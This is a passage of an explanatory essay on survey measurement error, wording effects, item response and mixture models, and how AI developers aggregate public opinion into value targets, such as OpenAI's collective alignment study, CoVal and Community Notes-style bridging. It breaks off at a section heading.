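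Lauderdale and colleagues also merged the answer options into three (move policy left, keep it, move it right). The ideological share rose to 20%, and the unstable share fell by the same amount. People seem to have more stable views on which way policy should move than on how far.

ε combines sheer error, the shifting considerations that Zaller and Feldman describe, coin-tossing and any real change of mind in the six weeks, and two interviews aren't enough to separate them. Lauderdale and colleagues propose adding a third interview to separate out real change, using Converse's comparison of adjacent and distant interviews. The design also can't show how much of η is opinion and how much is a lasting reaction to the wording, since everyone answered the same wording both times. More interviews wouldn't separate these, so the study would need a second wording.

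In the panels that Freeder and colleagues assembled, some people placed the parties correctly on none of four issues. Their stability was .68 in the Patterson panel, where all the interviews took place within 1976, but .25, .21 and .23 in Britain for interviews three, four and five years apart. Random answers would give about 0 at any interval, and measurement error alone would give the same figure at every interval. The difference suggests that many people who can't place the parties have opinions that last for months but not for years. The comparison is rough, because the panels come from different countries and used different questions, and few British respondents were in this group.

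### Recent estimates, and randomness in the people themselves

Estimates since 2020 suggest that some questions contain less error than the older studies assumed, and that error varies widely between issues. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* (2025) reports an experiment that separated attitudes from random error, the habit of agreeing and the effect of the answer format. On average, attitudes accounted for 76% of the variance in answers to issue questions and random error for 23%, leaving little for the other two sources. Five-point scales generally worked better than eleven-point ones, and less sophisticated respondents gave poorer data. If American panels typically had this much error, it would lower the correlation between two interviews to about .76, and changes in opinion would have to account for the rest of the fall to .46.

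Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) analysed nine panels, allowed for measurement error in several ways, and found that attitudes to immigration were remarkably stable over time and barely responded to major economic and political shocks. This is consistent with the 2014 survey, where immigration was among the issues with the least instability. Because stability varies by issue, a single figure for "the share of people with real opinions" will mislead anyone who applies it to one subject.

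Jenke and King reject both traditional explanations. They argue that a large part of the instability is randomness inherent in human beings, just as two scans of the same patient differ, however good the scanner is, because blood flows and lungs move. To test this, they told respondents in one survey that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices with the same odds each time. Anyone maximising their chances should have chosen A every time. In eight experiments of this kind, between 45% and 66% of people mixed their choices.

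Some of that mixing may be deliberate. A voter who splits four offices between two candidates could be hedging, which is different from giving two answers to one question. Jenke and King's repeated questions are better evidence that answers vary for reasons other than a change of opinion, because 23% of people answered them inconsistently within minutes. Jenke and King also primed people with the same content before each repetition, so that they would have the same considerations in mind, and instability hardly changed. That counts against the idea that passing considerations explain most of the instability, at least for choices between hypothetical candidates. But randomness common to all people can't by itself explain why stability varied so much with knowledge of the party positions.

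The 23% is compatible with two very different publics. In one, 54% of people always give the same answer and 46% toss a coin. In the other, everyone leans one way and follows that lean 87% of the time. If the two options are equally popular, even a third repetition can't tell these apart, because both publics would have 65% or 66% of people giving the same answer three times. With four repetitions they separate:

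| Pattern of four answers | 46% toss a coin, 54% never change | Everyone follows a lean 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 60% | 57% |
| Three and one | 23% | 35% |
| Two and two | 17% | 8% |

The share of two–two splits is twice as high in the first public. Freeder and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, who analyzed panels interviewed four times using mixture models, which allow for different kinds of respondents. Their results were closer to Converse's view than to the measurement-error account. The interviews were much more than a few minutes apart, so respondents also had time to change their minds.

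### Tests to run on a new scale

A survey organisation can measure the noise in a new ten-item scale by asking three of the items again near the end of the same interview, after unrelated questions. With so short a gap, differences between the two answers can't be changes of mind. Jenke and King list three assumptions behind this comparison: nothing relevant happened in between, people don't remember their first answer, and those who drop out are no less consistent than those who stay. Repeating the items within one survey nearly guarantees that the first and third hold. The remaining risk is that people remember their first answer, although none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with this design mentioned seeing a question twice.

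The same people should then answer the whole scale again after a few months, and preferably a third time after a year or more. If answers to an item correlate at .60 when it is repeated within the interview and at .45 a year later, Spearman's correction puts the stability of the opinion at .45/.60, or three quarters. At the second interview, a random half should get a different wording of each item. If their answers correlate with the first answers at only .40, compared with .50 for people who got the original wording again, the difference is a lasting reaction to the words. Repeating the original wording for everyone would have counted that reaction as opinion.

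Next, the organisation should split the sample by knowledge of the subject. Placement questions are the best-tested measure of this where parties or candidates have taken clear sides. On other subjects, respondents could say which of two groups supports a proposal, or what the proposal would change, but the analyst would have to check that their answers predict stability as placement does. Estimating a correlation of about .40 to within .10 either way takes roughly 270 people, so if a tenth of the public belongs to the least informed group, the panel needs about 2,700 people. Merging the lowest groups would reduce that number. Correlations alone aren't enough, because of the difference in spread, so the analyst should also report how many points people moved and how many stayed on the same side.

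The last comparison is between the stability of single items and that of the scale, within each group. Suppose the average item has a stability of .22 in the least informed group. If these people's attitudes are steady and the questions are merely noisy, the ten-item scale should have a stability of about .74. A result near .70 would mean that the scale is measuring opinions that were obscured by noise in the single questions. A result near .40 would mean that these people's answers have little in common from one interview to the next beyond what one question already showed, and that more items of the same kind won't help. The items may also be measuring ten separate, stable opinions. Low correlations between the items within one interview and high correlations when each item is repeated would point to that explanation, and the analyst should then report the policies separately.

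People who return for a second interview are not a representative sample of those who gave the first. In the 2014 survey, 513 of the 1,137 respondents returned, and they knew somewhat more about politics than those who didn't. Lauderdale and colleagues concluded that their estimate of instability was, if anything, too low. An organisation can partly correct for this by weighting the returning respondents to match the original sample's political knowledge.

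## Getting from a score to a majority on a specific policy

A reliable, stable scale can still mislead someone who wants to know which policies people favour. A score describes a person's general leaning across several questions, so using scores to find the majority position on a particular policy assumes that people's opinions on that policy follow from their general leaning. Political scientists who study how well politicians represent voters have argued for years about whether this is true.

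### Five voters who all look moderate

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, imagines a member of Congress who polls the district's five voters on five bills. A majority takes the liberal side on every bill, although each voter takes the conservative side on some. The answers below fit his description, with 1 for a liberal answer and 0 for a conservative one.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Liberal answers |
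|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Bill B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Bill C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Bill D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Bill E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

A member who always votes with the majority casts five liberal votes and scores 1.0. A researcher who compared scores would conclude that the member is more liberal than every constituent. To match their 0.6, the member would have to vote against the majority on two bills (any two would do), and would then agree with 13 of the 25 answers in the table instead of 15. This happens because the majorities depend on which bills the liberal answers were about, and a voter's score includes only how many there were.

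Ahler and Broockman, in *The Delegate Paradox*, found the same pattern among real people. They took the five survey respondents closest to the political middle of the Californian district that Adam Schiff represented in 2009. Each gave three or four liberal answers on five bills, including the economic stimulus and Barack Obama's health care reform, and most of the five took the liberal side on every bill. Schiff cast five liberal votes, which agreed with 18 of the 25 answers. An imaginary moderate who opposed the stimulus would score 0.8, much closer to the constituents' average of 0.72, but would agree with only 17 answers. (Ahler and Broockman print an agreement rate of .64 for this moderate, but the answers in their table give 17/25, or .68.)

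One answer in 25 is a tiny difference, and the example only illustrates the argument. Ahler and Broockman's main evidence comes from six years of a large American survey, with almost 240,000 responses, that asked people how they would have voted on bills before Congress. They calculated how polarised members would look if they always voted with the majority in their districts. These hypothetical members were clearly more polarised than their constituents, though real members, especially Republicans, were more polarised still. Polarised scores in a legislature are therefore weak evidence that its members ignore what the public wants on individual bills. However, wording effects can affect any of these majorities that comes from a single question.

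### What people with middling scores want

Broockman used the 2014 survey that Lauderdale and colleagues later reanalysed to test what a moderate score means. For each of twelve issues, the survey listed seven policies from left to right. Policy 4 was moderate, and policies 3 and 5 were the parties' typical positions. Policies 1, 2, 6 and 7 went further left or right than almost any member of the nearer party would go.

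When he averaged each person's answers across the issues, most people landed near 4, which makes the public look content with moderate policy. He then counted the answers issue by issue and averaged those counts. On the typical issue, only 18% chose the moderate option and 45% chose one of the four policies beyond the parties' positions. The results for four of the issues show how much the personal averages hide:

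| Issue | Options 1–3 (left) | Option 4 | Options 5–7 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| Taxes | 71% | 5% | 23% |
| Immigration | 33% | 9% | 57% |
| Unions | 20% | 14% | 67% |

Large majorities wanted policy to the left of the middle option on Medicare and taxes, and to the right of it on immigration and unions. Many people must have held both kinds of view, so their averages fell near the centre.

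Broockman tested whether people with middling scores were more inclined than others to choose moderate policies. He fitted an item response model to 21 separate yes-or-no questions and compared each person's score with the number of extreme policies they had chosen. If moderate scores meant moderate preferences, people at the two ends of the scale should have chosen extreme policies more often than those in the middle. He found a weak relationship in the opposite direction (p = .09).

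Random error probably inflates the 45% figure for extremists. It scatters answers in both directions, so some people who truly prefer option 4 will mark option 2 or 6, and instability accounted for almost half the variance in this survey. Random error is much less likely to explain the lopsided results in the table, because it usually pulls a large majority towards an even split. The direction of those majorities is therefore more certain than the share of extremists.

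Broockman also used the survey to test the claim that answers are just a general ideology plus error. If they were, someone's answer on taxes should predict their later answer on immigration about as well as it predicts their later answer on taxes. Between interviews, the average correlation was .56 for answers to the same question and .13 for answers on different issues. Dividing .13 by .56 suggests that only about a quarter of the lasting variation is shared across issues. Part of the .56 may again be a lasting reaction to the question's wording.

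Suppose a general attitude accounts for a quarter of the lasting differences in opinion on a policy that divides the public evenly. A person with an average score is equally likely to be on either side, and someone one standard deviation to the left of average has a 72% chance of taking the left-hand side. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, so for most of the public, even a perfectly measured score predicts their side only modestly better than a coin toss.

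Legislators' scores are more informative. Broockman asked a volunteer sample of state legislators the same questions, and their answers were so consistent that averaging by person and averaging by issue gave similar results. He also accepts using scales to compare how inclined different groups are towards liberal policies in general, when the specific policies don't matter.

### The claim that most voters fit one dimension

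A middling score could come from a mix of left-wing and right-wing views, from centrist views on every issue, or from careless answers. Yes-or-no questions make these hard to tell apart, because someone just past the dividing line between yes and no gives the same answer as someone far beyond it.

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, tried to separate the three with a mixture model, which estimates which type of respondent each person most resembles. Each type has its own formula for the probability that person i says yes to question j:

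- **Ideological:** F(a_j(θ_i − b_j))
- **Non-ideological:** p_j
- **Inattentive:** 0.5

The ideological formula is the logistic item response model with one left–right dimension. Fowler and colleagues call this type "Downsian", after Anthony Downs, the economist known for a theory of voting along a single line. Non-ideological people, whom they call "Conversian" after Converse, say yes to question j with probability p_j, and their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to the next. Inattentive people say yes to each question with probability one half.

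The software calculates how probable a person's whole set of answers would be under each formula, then combines this with its estimate of how common each type is to get the probability that the person belongs to each type. Fowler (2022) reports that 73% of almost 300,000 Americans surveyed had views that fitted a single ideology. Fowler and colleagues concluded that people of this type with scores in the middle third really hold centrist views and matter a great deal in elections.

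If that is right, a scale is a much better guide to policy opinion than Broockman's survey suggests. The ideological formula would give the probability of each answer from a person's score and the question's threshold, and a person near the middle of the scale would want moderate policies on most issues.

### Why the three-quarters figure is in doubt

In *Moderates*, a letter that reuses the earlier title, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object to the formula for non-ideological people. The formula has one value of p_j per question, so everyone of this type has the same probability of saying yes to a given question. Non-ideological voters can differ in many ways, but it allows only one pattern of probabilities.

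For example, suppose a survey has ten evenly split questions, five on the economy and five on social issues. The model estimates that non-ideological people give the conservative answer with probability .8 on the economy and .2 on social issues. Anna gives four conservative answers on the economy and one on social issues. Her exact answers have a probability of .8⁸ × .2² = .0067 under the non-ideological formula and .5¹⁰ = .00098 under the ideological formula, which places her in the middle of the scale. If the types are equally common, she is about 7 times as likely to be non-ideological as ideological under the model.

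Ben has the reverse mixture, with one conservative answer on the economy and four on social issues. His answers have a probability of .8² × .2⁸ = .0000016 under the non-ideological formula and .00098 under the ideological one. The model favours calling him ideological by about 600 to 1, and since his score is in the middle, he counts as a moderate. His views are exactly as mixed as Anna's. (The inattentive formula also gives .00098, so the model needs questions that split unevenly to tell Ben from someone answering at random.)

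Broockman and Lauderdale describe the same problem geometrically. The ideological type is a line that the software can place anywhere among the respondents, and the non-ideological type is a single point. Most people will be nearer to the line than to the point, even if they aren't close to the line.

To see how large the error might be, they simulated 15,000 voters answering 75 yes-or-no questions, with five questions on each of 15 subjects. A third of the voters had opinions on each subject that were unrelated to their opinions on the others. For another third, a general ideology determined half the variation in their opinions, and for the rest it determined all of it. By design, a third of the opinions in every group were moderate. The model sorted the voters as follows:

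| Simulated voters | Classed as ideological | Classed as non-ideological | Classed as ideological and moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general ideology | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Ideology determines half | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Ideology determines all | 94% | 6% | 18% |

The model classified three quarters of the voters who had no ideology as ideological. It also classified them as moderates about twice as often as it did the other voters, although their opinions were no more moderate.

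In the *Online Appendix* to the letter, the share of non-ideological voters whom the model misclassified ranged from 3% to 84%, depending on the number of subjects and questions in the survey. With twenty subjects, the share averaged 9% when the survey asked one question on each and 79% when it asked ten. Answers to several questions on one subject are correlated for reasons unrelated to ideology, and only the ideological one of the three formulas allows answers to be correlated.

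The critics made up the simulated voters, so these figures can't show how far off the 73% is. In a test closer to the real data, Broockman and Lauderdale used the original surveys to generate artificial ones with the same numbers of people, the same average answers and nearly the same correlations between questions. They drew every artificial respondent from a single distribution, with no distinct types, but the model still classed almost the same share as ideological in each survey. A population without distinct types can therefore produce a figure like 73%.

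Fowler and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, though the letter thanks Fowler for his comments. Their original article also tried a model with two ideological dimensions. It classed even more people as ideological, which they took as a sign that the one-dimensional model might undercount such people. Broockman and Lauderdale think the second dimension makes the same problem worse, because two dimensions can fit more people's answers than one.

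The critique shows that the three-quarters figure can't be taken as the share of voters whose views on particular policies follow from their ideology, but it doesn't establish the true share. Broockman and Lauderdale compare the 73% with much lower figures, such as the estimate that ideology accounts for about a quarter of the stable variation in opinion, but a share of variation isn't a share of people. Ideology could be the best single description of most people and still explain only a little about each of them. Broockman and Lauderdale also report an experiment by Ahler and Broockman that is more relevant to the use of scores, in which only 30% of voters preferred a candidate who matched their general ideology to one who matched their particular mix of views.

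The evidence favours measuring what the public wants on a policy by asking about that policy. Fowler and colleagues were right to distinguish real centrists, mixed voters and inattentive respondents and to try to count each group, but yes-or-no answers from one interview aren't enough to do so. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering a range of policies on each issue and interviewing the same people more than once.

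### Averaging over wordings and averaging over issues

Asking about one policy brings back the problem that scales were meant to solve, because the answer depends on the wording. The remedy is still to average, but over different wordings of a question about that policy. The difference is clear if each answer has four parts:

answer = g + s + w + e

Here g is the person's general attitude and e is the unstable part, as in Lauderdale and colleagues' model. The lasting question-specific part now splits into s, the part of the person's opinion specific to this policy, and w, their reaction to the wording. Their real opinion on the policy is g + s.

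Suppose these parts make up 14%, 32%, 10% and 44% of the variance and are independent across policies and wordings. The shares roughly follow the split that Lauderdale and colleagues estimated, with the added assumption that about a quarter of the lasting question-specific part is a reaction to the wording. The table shows how much of the variation in people's real opinions on one policy each measure can account for.

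| Measure | Share of opinion on the policy it accounts for |
|---|---|
| One question about the policy | 46% |
| Average of ten wordings about the policy | 89% |
| Average of ten questions on ten policies, including this one | 28% |
| Average of 100 questions on 100 policies, including this one | 30% |

Averaging over wordings shrinks w and e but leaves g and s intact. Averaging over policies also shrinks s, so the ten-policy scale is a worse guide to opinion on this policy than the single question, even though it measures g far more reliably. Adding another 90 policies barely helps, because g accounts for only 30% of the variance in real opinion on this policy (.14/.46).

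To find out what the majority thinks, one wording per person is still enough, provided different people get different wordings.

### Estimating a majority averaged over wordings

A majority averaged over wordings is the level of support for one policy, estimated by asking about it in several wordings. A polling organisation could estimate it as follows.

1. Fix the policy in writing, including who would do what and what would happen otherwise. A stronger version is a different policy. In Broockman's survey, 71% chose one of the three left-hand options on taxes, but only 43% chose one of the two furthest left. Averaging those two figures would describe support for neither.
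2. Collect the wordings that count and settle how much weight each one gets, before seeing any answers.
3. Give each respondent one of the wordings at random. Ask everyone the same three or four other items on the subject.
4. Fit an item response model and compare how strongly each wording depends on the attitude behind the common items. If one wording has a very different loading, or relates differently to other attitudes, it may ask about something else, and the organisation should report it separately.
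5. Convert the support for each wording, P, into a threshold, τ = −F⁻¹(P), where F is the bell-curve function.
6. Average the thresholds and convert the result back into a percentage, F(−τ̄), where τ̄ is the average.
7. Publish that percentage together with the lowest and highest support that any wording received.

Averaging thresholds gives nearly the same answer as averaging percentages when support is between about 30% and 70%. Outside that range the two can differ, because a rewording that makes a statement harder to accept lowers agreement by fewer percentage points when almost everyone or almost nobody agrees.

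Step 4 prevents the most serious mistake. Smith's "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" items would average to about 40% on the threshold scale, but they probably measure partly different attitudes, so 40% may not be the level of support for any single policy.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the polling organisation whose two wordings drew 56% and 44% was asking about a cap on rents. It adds two more wordings and asks 2,000 new people, 500 for each version. It does the same for a law on sick pay. With invented results and equal weights, the calculation looks like this:

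| Wording | Rent cap: support | Rent cap: threshold | Sick pay: support | Sick pay: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 0.15 | 58% | −0.20 |
| B | 48% | 0.05 | 62% | −0.31 |
| C | 52% | −0.05 | 66% | −0.41 |
| D | 56% | −0.15 | 71% | −0.55 |
| Average | 50% | 0.00 | 64% | −0.37 |

Wording matters about equally for the two policies. Support varies across wordings by 12 points for the rent cap and 13 for sick pay. With 500 people per wording, chance alone would usually produce a range of about five points. The policies differ in how far their average support is from 50%.

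The organisation should report that the public is evenly divided on the rent cap, with support between 44% and 56% depending on the wording. The usual margin of error for 2,000 people is about two points either way. If the four wordings are treated as a sample of those the organisation could have used, the margin is about eight points, because four are too few to estimate the average across all of them precisely.

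On sick pay, average support is 64%, with a margin of about nine points by the same reasoning, so even the low end is above 50%. Support is 58% under the least favourable wording. After allowing for sampling error, support varies across wordings with a standard deviation of about five points, so support under another wording from the same set would have to be nearly three standard deviations below the average to fall under 50%. The estimate of that spread is rough, but a majority would very probably remain if the question were reworded.

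Many policies will fall between these cases. If the four wordings gave 47%, 53%, 58% and 62%, the average would be 55%, and the wider margin would run from about 45% to 65%. Unless the organisation adds more wordings, the fair summary is that three of the four wordings show a majority.

### Who decides which wordings count

The choice of wordings can determine whether a policy has a majority. If the organisation dropped wording A from the rent question as unfair, average support would rise to 52%, while dropping wording D instead would lower it to 48%. The sick pay result is much less sensitive to such decisions. Average support is at least 58% however the four wordings are weighted, and a fifth wording with equal weight would need support as low as 7% to bring the average down to 50%.

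Statistical methods can't identify which wording is neutral, just as data can't determine the zero point of a latent scale. People have to choose the wording, and anyone who intends to act on the result, such as a government, a campaign or an AI developer, has an interest in that choice.

One safeguard would be to let the policy's supporters and opponents submit equal numbers of wordings. An independent panel could then reject any that misdescribe the policy, for example by asking people who have read the full proposal whether the question is accurate. Since one side may still write more persuasive questions, the panel should publish every wording, including the rejected ones, and the results for those used in the survey, so that critics can recalculate the average with different weights.

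The organisation can also report a separate average for each side's wordings. If opponents wrote A and B and supporters wrote C and D, support for the rent cap would be 46% on the opponents' wordings and 54% on the supporters'. For sick pay the figures would be 60% and 69%, a majority in favour on both sides' wordings.

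## Choosing what an AI value target should be built from

An AI developer who wants a value target to follow public opinion has to decide what to count, known as the unit of aggregation. Projects so far have counted rankings of whole answers, ratings of single criteria, votes on short statements and endorsements of named values. This choice determines where a wording effect can enter the target and whether anyone would notice it.

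### What existing projects count

OpenAI's value target is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts where the best reply is a matter of judgement. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model then read the Spec and ranked the same four answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

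Each data point in this study is one person's ranking of four answers. Participants judge behaviour they can see, which is easier than judging a principle. But they can prefer an answer because it is shorter or friendlier than the others, and they can't choose an answer that the researchers left out. The 80% figure also depends on which model interprets the Spec because, as OpenAI acknowledges, different models may interpret the same sentence differently.

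Because participants gave rankings, not rules, the researchers had to infer rules from the largest disagreements. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested which ones brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. Some proposals clarified a passage whose principle the participants already shared, and others changed the principle. Company reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that participants had little reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation.

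OpenAI did not ask the participants about the final proposals, so it never measured whether a majority supported any of the new rules. The participants showed where their views differed from the Spec, and the company decided how to respond. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as a regular source of changes, along with safety policies, new products and problems that staff find in testing.

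In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from the same study into a dataset. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The unit is one person's rating of one criterion for one prompt, which records the direction and strength of a preference.

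A criterion adds points to every answer that satisfies it. The number of points is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If sixteen people give a criterion an average rating of +6, it is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so a criterion in one person's own words has only one rater. If that person rated it +10, it is worth 10 × 1 = 10 points, almost as much as the criterion that sixteen people rated.

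A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites every criterion as a positive instruction, merges those that repeat one another, and keeps the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. Merging roughly averages over different wordings, which should reduce the effect of any one of them. Rewriting is riskier, because it assumes that people who dislike a behaviour would endorse a rule against it. Rugg's experiment with "forbid" and "allow" gives reason to doubt this assumption.

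The selection can also hide a disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average rated two conflicting criteria positively, one for keeping to economics without moral commentary and one for pointing out the drawbacks for women. CoVal-core includes a criterion about gender equality but not the one against moral commentary.

Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the order of the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, and the short version did as well as the long one. The 75% figure is probably higher because averaging removes much of the noise and disagreement in individual rankings.

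An earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), counted agreement with single statements. Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using Polis, an online platform where participants can also write their own statements. Each statement had one wording, usually its author's. All the statements used the same answer options, so a habit of agreeing could have raised support for every one.

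### Broad values and spoken-for people

Some researchers count endorsements of broad values instead. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 people online to identify the values an AI system should reflect in Sri Lanka. They treated 41 questions as measures of 51 latent values and calculated the share of people who endorsed each value, averaging the shares when several questions measured the same one. They kept the 40 values with more than 50% endorsement and used them to label about 150,000 training examples and a test for AI models.

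Muthugala and colleagues noticed a wording effect early on. Many people chose "not very important" options when asked directly how important "political freedom" was, but people endorsed the same idea more strongly when a question described a situation. They concluded that the term was unfamiliar and that people did not reject the value itself, so they put more emphasis on scenarios. The researchers give no figures for this comparison.

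Political freedom still got only 43% in the full survey and fell below the cut. If, hypothetically, one direct question about it had 20% endorsement and one scenario had 66%, the average would be 43% and the value would be excluded. With three such scenarios and one direct question, the average would be 54.5% and the value would be included. Democracy, with 11%, and anti-corruption, with 8%, also fell below the cut. It is hard to believe that so few Sri Lankans care about corruption, and Muthugala and colleagues caution that the low figures describe how people answered these particular questions and may not show how important the values are. Even so, none of the training examples is labeled with any of the three values.

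A single word can also cover several different wishes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A target that simply listed "truthfulness" would hide this disagreement. The percentages are approximate, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately.

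In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried representing people with AI agents instead of counting their answers. Each agent interviews one person about a topic in AI safety, then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafts a budget that divides money between four priorities and revises it during the discussion. The budget is therefore built from each person's priorities, as their agent argues for them.

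In an experiment with 746 Americans, participants' satisfaction with this process averaged 6.9 out of 10. Joining the discussion themselves averaged 7.6, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone averaged 6.1. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the other two processes on a separate questionnaire, but only about half on the ten-point rating. The other agents in each discussion played invented people, so the experiment measures how people feel about this kind of representation, not whether the budgets would match public opinion.

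An agent's influence also depended on how it spoke and which AI model it ran on. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's own preference if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated preferences in numbers or spoke later. The influence of speaking style resembles a wording effect, since two people with identical priorities could get different results if their agents expressed them differently. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

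### Support that remains after accounting for viewpoints

A simple majority vote can reflect which side had more voters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains that Polis deals with this by grouping voters by how they vote, then promoting statements that have support across the groups. One way to score this support is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. A statement with 90% support in the first and 20% in the second has 76% support overall but scores .90 × .20 = .18. A statement with 65% support in both has less support overall but scores .42.

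Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that began under the name Birdwatch, does something similar without dividing people into groups. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts the rating that person u gives note n:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generously this person rates, and i_n is how helpful people find the note, whatever their viewpoint. The last term is the latent part, in which f_u is the person's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. The predicted rating rises if f_u and f_n have the same sign and falls if their signs differ.

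The program chooses the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. People who rate notes alike end up with similar values of f_u, even though the program has no labels for who is on the left or the right. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each i_u and i_n, but only 0.03 times the square of each f_u and f_n, so the program explains ratings by viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high i_n only if people like it more than their viewpoints predict.

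The table shows two invented notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ is 0.2, every i_u is 0, half of the users have f_u = 1 and the rest have f_u = −1, and there is no penalty.

| | Average rating, f_u = 1 | Average rating, f_u = −1 | Share of ratings from f_u = 1 | Overall average | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

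Note 1 has the higher overall average because most of its ratings came from people who share its viewpoint. The model discounts that support and ranks Note 2 first. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the basic rule labels a note helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower, while notes in between need more ratings. X would therefore show Note 2 but not Note 1.

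This is the one-factor model with notes in place of survey items. The loading is f_n, the attitude is f_u, and the intercept is μ + i_n. The i_u term allows for people who habitually agree. An attitude survey normally uses the model to estimate people's positions, but Community Notes uses it to rank the notes.

A developer could do the same with statements about AI behaviour and get a list of specific statements that people with different outlooks support. However, the method ranks statements by their intercept, and a wording that makes everybody more likely to agree raises it. Accounting for viewpoints therefore protects a statement's score only from lopsided participation.

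The method also gives broad agreement priority over majority support, and a developer who used it would need to justify that priority. If 60% of a population had f_u = 1, and 90% of them and 10% of everyone else supported a policy, the policy would have 58% support overall. In the simplified example, its i_n would be 0.3, below the line.

Requiring broad agreement can also favour vague statements. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write policy statements in ordinary prose, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because all the agents already agreed. To study real disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority meant less for another. The agents spoke for simulated people, but human participants may be just as ready to accept a statement that commits nobody to a trade-off.

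There is good evidence that the method works for its original purpose. Birdwatch previously showed notes when at least 84% of their ratings were helpful, a rule that coordinated groups could exploit. In surveys of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people of different political affiliations judged the notes chosen by the new method more helpful than those chosen by a baseline without the bridging step.

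One latent dimension was probably too few, though. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with a second dimension. The first dimension was left against right, and they interpreted the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added little.

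They then looked at notes that had many ratings and hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since they had a low i_n in both versions of the model. The one-dimensional model loses the information that people at one end of the second dimension supported these notes. A developer who used the method on statements about AI would have to decide how many kinds of disagreement a statement must bridge.

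### What a latent target would offer

A developer could go further and set the target as a position on the latent dimension, such as the public's average score on a scale from strict to permissive. The developer would then train the model to behave as a person at that position would.

The usual argument for building a target from scale scores is that they contain less noise than single answers. That matters little for a target that describes a whole population, because random errors mostly cancel. It matters more for small groups, or for an assistant that adapts to each user and has to estimate one person's views from a few answers.

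A latent target also gives less power to whoever writes any one question. If a campaign group rewords one question in a ten-item scale and moves its result by twelve points, the average moves by only 1.2 points, which would rarely change a decision. With shifts of that size, the group would have to influence all ten questions to move the average by twelve points. The protection disappears if the other nine wordings share the same bias.

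The most attractive argument for using a scale is that it can cover cases no survey has asked about, since an assistant meets far more situations than any poll could include. If opinions about different behaviours follow from one attitude, measuring that attitude should predict opinions about a new behaviour. CoVal's criteria, by contrast, apply only to the prompts for which people rated them, and OpenAI concedes that deciding whether opinions about one conversation support a general rule is not an exact science.

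To predict support for a new policy, however, the item response model requires the policy's loading and difficulty, which researchers normally estimate by asking people about it. Suppose experts correctly guess a loading of 0.7 but can say only that the difficulty lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Predicted support could then be anywhere from 36% to 64%. A score is more useful for predicting which people are more likely to support a new policy than whether most people will.

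### Why a latent target is hard to defend

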